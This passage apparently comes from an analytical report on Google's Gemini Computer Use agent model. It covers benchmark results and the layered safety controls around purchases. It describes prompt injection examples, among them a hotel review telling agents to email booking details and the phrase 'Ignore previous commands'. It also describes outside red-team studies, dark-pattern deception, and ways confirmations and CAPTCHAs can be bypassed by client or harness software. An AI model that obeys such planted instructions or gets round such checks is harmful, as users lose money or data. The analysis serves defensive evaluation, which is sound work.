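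The model did worse outside the browser. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) collected 1,258 commands that eight blind people gave to an agent over three weeks while using desktop programs such as Word and Excel. The agent originally ran on GPT-5, and the researchers later replayed the commands with four other models. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of them, Claude Sonnet 48.5% and Gemini 43.9%, while two openly available models completed fewer. Every model received a structured description of the screen as well as a screenshot, and had to answer in the researchers' own action format, so the test didn't closely match the way Google meant its model to work.

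*Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI agents on freelance projects, reports that the Computer Use model struggled in the test's desktop environment, and used the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. This supports Google's warning that it had not optimised the model for desktops.

### The same benchmarks in late 2026

Agents have since scored close to 100% on Online-Mind2Web. In August 2026, Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, which tracks official results, ranked an agent from the company Hark first, with 97.7% under human judging. Yutori's own newer agent scored 97.3% overall and 96.1% on the hard tasks, where Gemini had scored 55.4%.

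WebVoyager also has little room left to separate strong models, and its scores are no easier to compare. In *CUA-Lite* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scores 90.4%, barely more than Google reported for a far weaker model a year earlier. *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, kept by the browser vendor Steel.dev, lists an agent at 99.19%. Researchers still mix task sets. The WebVoyager column in *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) includes some scores from a refreshed set of 595 tasks, while other versions of the benchmark have 643, 559 and 535.

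On AndroidWorld, *CUA-Lite* apparently has Claude Opus 5 at 81.0%, about 11 points above Gemini's 2025 score.

On OSWorld-Verified, *CUA-Master* (2026) reports 86.3% for Claude Opus 5, and *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 86.2% for a model that works from screenshots alone. The best score in Google's table was 61.4%. Researchers have begun moving to OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 much longer desktop workflows. Opus 5 scored 64.2% on it, averaging an hour and 46 minutes per workflow, compared with nine minutes per task on OSWorld-Verified. In July 2026 the official leader, Claude Opus 4.8, had fully completed only 20.6% of the workflows, though partly finished workflows may count differently in the two scores.

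## What the safety controls did and left to developers

The model could fill in and submit an order form, so its mistakes could cost money or expose private data. Google ran some checks on the model's actions, but the developer's client carried out every action, and several of the protections worked only if the developer had built the client to enforce them.

### The risks Google named

In its launch announcement, Google DeepMind named three risks of agents that control computers. Users might deliberately misuse the model, for instance by having it open fake accounts and get past CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep out bots. The model might behave unexpectedly, for instance by typing a customer's address into a public comment box instead of a delivery form. Web pages might also mislead it through scams or prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the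 model reads. For example, a hotel review could contain an instruction for AI agents to email the guest's booking details to a stranger.

Google's developer guide gives an example of a scam. A user wants to buy a Pixel phone, and the agent comes across an offer of a free one for completing a survey. Google warned that there was some chance the model would complete the survey.

In the model card, Google groups the risks differently, putting prompt injection under intentional misuse and making the release of harmful or sensitive content, such as hateful text or personal information, a separate category. The announcement's grouping is more useful for thinking about defences, because in a prompt injection the user is the victim and the attacker is whoever wrote the text on the page. Training a model to refuse harmful requests from users doesn't help much when the user's request is harmless, such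 as finding a hotel.

### Who ran each layer

Google trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions, such as making a purchase, downloading a file or sending a message on the user's behalf, and to ask for confirmation before taking them when the developer's instructions required it.

Google's per-step safety service checked each action the model proposed. It could allow the action, require confirmation from the user, or block it. Actions that needed confirmation included making payments, sending messages, opening health or financial records, and changing files. The service blocked actions that Google's policies prohibited, as well as sites known for illegal or dangerous content. Because it was separate from the model, it might catch a harmful action even after a web page had fooled the model. Google did not explain how the service reached its decisions or how much of the task it took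 into account.

Developers could add their own rules in a system instruction, which is text the model receives along with the task. Google's sample instruction required the model to get permission before logging in, accepting terms of service, sending an email or completing a purchase, among other actions, and to do everything else without asking. Because a system instruction is only text, the model may misread it or fail to follow it.

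Google's terms of use also forbade developers from bypassing a required confirmation, but the rule had little technical enforcement. After the user agreed, the client carried out the action and then sent Google a field called `safety_acknowledgement`, set to true, but a client could also set that field without asking the user.

### A purchase, up to the final click

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a Pixel phone from a particular shop, and the developer has used Google's sample instructions. The model proposes `navigate` with the shop's address, the safety service allows it, and the client loads the page. A cookie banner appears. Google's guide gives accepting a cookie banner as an example of an action that needs confirmation, so the client asks the user.

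The model then finds the phone and adds it to the basket. Under the sample instructions, it has to ask again before logging in and before entering a card number. It fills in the delivery address and reaches the "Confirm Purchase" button.

At this point the sample instructions tell the model to stop and ask the user to approve the order. If the model proposes the click anyway, the safety service should mark it `require_confirmation`. The client then shows the user the service's explanation and clicks the button only if the user agrees.

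Google's basic sample client would have handled both cases badly. If the model had replied with a question about the order, the reply would have contained no function call, so the client would have printed the question under "Agent finished" and closed the browser.

The sample also executed function calls without checking for a safety decision. The code for asking the user to confirm an action was in a separate part of the guide. If a developer copied only the basic loop, their client would have clicked "Confirm Purchase" even when the safety service required confirmation.

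Even a well-built client relied on the user to pay attention. This purchase involves at least four requests for permission, and someone who has just approved a cookie banner, a login and a card number may approve the order without reading it.

### What the developer had to add

Google advised developers to run the agent in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine or a browser profile with limited permissions. A misled agent would then have less to damage or steal. For example, it couldn't use passwords saved in the developer's everyday browser.

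Developers could also restrict which sites the agent visited. Google considered a list of permitted sites safer than a list of banned ones. An agent copying customer details between two websites needs only those two, and if the client refuses to load any other address, a hidden instruction can't make the agent send the details to a third. Ordinary code enforces this rule, so text on a web page can't override it. But the rule doesn't stop an attack that stays within a permitted site, such as a malicious review in the shop where the agent is buying a phone.

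Google also recommended logging prompts, screenshots, proposed actions, safety responses and the actions the client carried out. With both proposed and executed actions logged, a developer can tell whether the model chose the wrong action or the client ignored a warning. Google left developers to filter text for prompt injection as well.

Even with these measures, Google recommended close supervision for important tasks. It told developers to avoid using the model for critical decisions, sensitive data, or actions where they couldn't correct a serious error. The model card, however, lists "engaging in transactions on behalf of the user" among the suitable uses. Its examples are organising files and making appointments, which people can usually undo, but a bank transfer would be much harder to justify under Google's warning.

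### What Google's own evidence covered

According to the model card, specialist teams red-teamed the model, meaning they deliberately looked for weaknesses. Evaluators independent of the development team ran further tests, and Google held ethics and safety reviews before release. The card also relies on the safety evaluations Google had reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google published no results from this work in the card. It gave no rate of successful prompt injections and no error rate for the safety service, so developers couldn't tell how often the service missed a harmful action or interrupted a harmless one.

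The evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro are relevant because Google built the Computer Use model from it. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how Google continually tests past, current and future Gemini models with attacks that adapt to the target. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family yet, citing better protection against injections during tool use. But it made that claim almost five months before the Computer Use model came out, and further training can change how a model responds to an attack. Reading a malicious email through a tool is also a different task from deciding which button on a page to trust.

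In the model card, Google placed the model outside its Frontier Safety Framework, which it uses to check for capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as substantial help with cyberattacks. Google reasoned that developers could use the model only through the computer use tool, which limited it to browser and mobile controls.

Google had some reason not to repeat every knowledge test, since it might have learned very little from them. Developers could already ask Gemini 2.5 Pro dangerous questions, and training a version of it to click buttons probably added little to what it knew about subjects such as biology.

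But people use browsers to manage cloud servers, move money, and write and run code. Developers could also add their own actions to the tool, so its range of actions was less fixed than Google's reasoning suggests. Google DeepMind itself listed compromising security and controlling medical devices among the harmful actions its safety controls should prevent. Google had a reasonable case for not repeating tests of the model's knowledge, but a weak case for skipping tests of what the model could do with a browser, especially in a cyberattack.

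### Outside tests of related models

No outside group appears to have published a prompt injection test of the 2.5 Computer Use model. The closest evidence, which concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, is not encouraging.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Participants planted text in an email, file or web page that an agent would read. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding overall and 16.2% in the computer-use scenarios. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, were 0.5% and 1.1%.

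The paper has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but none from Google. Participants saw the models under random names, though, so they couldn't easily single out Google's. More importantly, the paper names only Gemini 2.5 Pro and doesn't mention the Computer Use version or its safety service, either of which might have stopped some attacks. Participants also knew far more than most real attackers would, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

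Before Google released its model, outside researchers had already published attack success rates for rival agents. *REDTEAMCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) presented 864 test cases in which text on a website was written to make an agent harm the user's computer or leak files from it. When the agents started on the page containing the attack, it succeeded 7.6% of the time against OpenAI's Operator and 42.9% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

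Combining these tests would not give a reliable ranking of Google's model against its rivals, because the attacks were different and the contest's rate counted every attempt, including ones that participants abandoned. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the contest, but Liao and colleagues later measured an attack success rate of 83% against it in runs that started from the beginning of the task.

Websites can also mislead an agent without hidden instructions. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested dark patterns, which are design tricks such as pre-selecting expensive shipping or hiding the cheaper option. The tricks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 75.6% of 600 artificial tasks, compared with 31% for people. When the researchers removed the tricks, the model completed every task correctly. They used their own harness, so the exact rate may not carry over to the Computer Use model. Still, confirmation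 before a purchase is less useful if the user sees only "Confirm order?" and not the shipping charge the shop added.

### The CAPTCHA that Gemini didn't solve

Simon Willison wrote that Gemini had solved a CAPTCHA on Google's site during the launch-day demo, but later retracted the post. He explained that Browserbase's browsers had CAPTCHA solving built in, and that a longer video showed Browserbase's software solving the CAPTCHA while Gemini was still reasoning about whether to do so (Willison, 2025).

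Google wanted its controls to prevent actions such as bypassing a CAPTCHA. In an example in the developer guide, the model proposes clicking "I'm not a robot" and the safety service requires confirmation. But the service checked only the actions the model proposed. Browserbase's software acted separately, so the agent as a whole could bypass a CAPTCHA even if the safety service worked correctly.

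The developer's client could also change the result. In the guide's example, the message asks the user to complete the CAPTCHA. But Google's sample code for confirmations only lets the user answer yes or no, and if they answer yes, the client carries out the model's click.

An agent's behaviour therefore depends on all the software around the model, called the harness. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by testing several models in six open-source harness set-ups. It counted an attack as resisted only if the agent could complete a harmless version of the same task, so that an agent got no credit for resisting an attack it was unable to carry out. With GPT-4o, the agent resisted 83.8% of attacks in one harness and 42.9% in another.

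### What changed in 2026

When Google built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026, it trained the model on attacks designed for computer use. Quiros also announced two optional safeguards for businesses. One required confirmation for sensitive or irreversible actions, and the other stopped a task when it detected a prompt injection.

The adversarial training may have helped against familiar attacks. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a benchmark's fixed, hand-written injections never succeeded against Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their automated attacker, which could learn from its failures and had up to ten attempts per case, succeeded in 28% of cases. Real attackers can also revise their text, so the 28% figure is more relevant to a developer whose agent will visit unfamiliar websites.

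Google also divided its confirmation rules into seven categories: payments, sensitive records, messages, new accounts, data changes, consent banners and legal agreements. Developers can switch off some of them. In Google's example, an agent that archives old log files runs with the data changes rule disabled, which makes sense if it would otherwise have to ask a person about every file. Switching off the payments rule for a shopping agent would be much riskier, because that rule covers the click that completes a purchase.

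Disabling a category may not stop the confirmations. On 25 June, the day after the launch, Tech Dev Notes recorded a new note in Google's guide telling developers that their applications must still handle safety decisions. The sample code in the May 2026 guide, which covered the 2.5 model, waited for the user to answer yes or no. The sample confirmation function in the October 2026 guide, written for the newer models, prints the explanation and continues without waiting for an answer. This function is a placeholder that developers must replace with code that asks the user.

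Prompt injection detection is off by default. When a developer turns it on, Google checks each screenshot for hidden instructions such as "Ignore previous commands" and blocks the action if it finds any. Several of Google's own code samples turn the feature on. Google hasn't explained why developers have to opt in.

Wu and colleagues tested Google's newer computer use tool with Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used each agent's recommended default settings, so prompt injection detection was presumably off. Harmful user requests succeeded 1.5% of the time, prompt injections 14.3%, and deceptive page designs 25.5%. Turning detection on might reduce the injection rate, but it is less likely to help with deceptive designs. For example, Wu and colleagues describe a course-selection form with an unnecessary credit card field, which an agent may fill in simply because it is there. The page contains no hidden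 instructions for a detector to flag.
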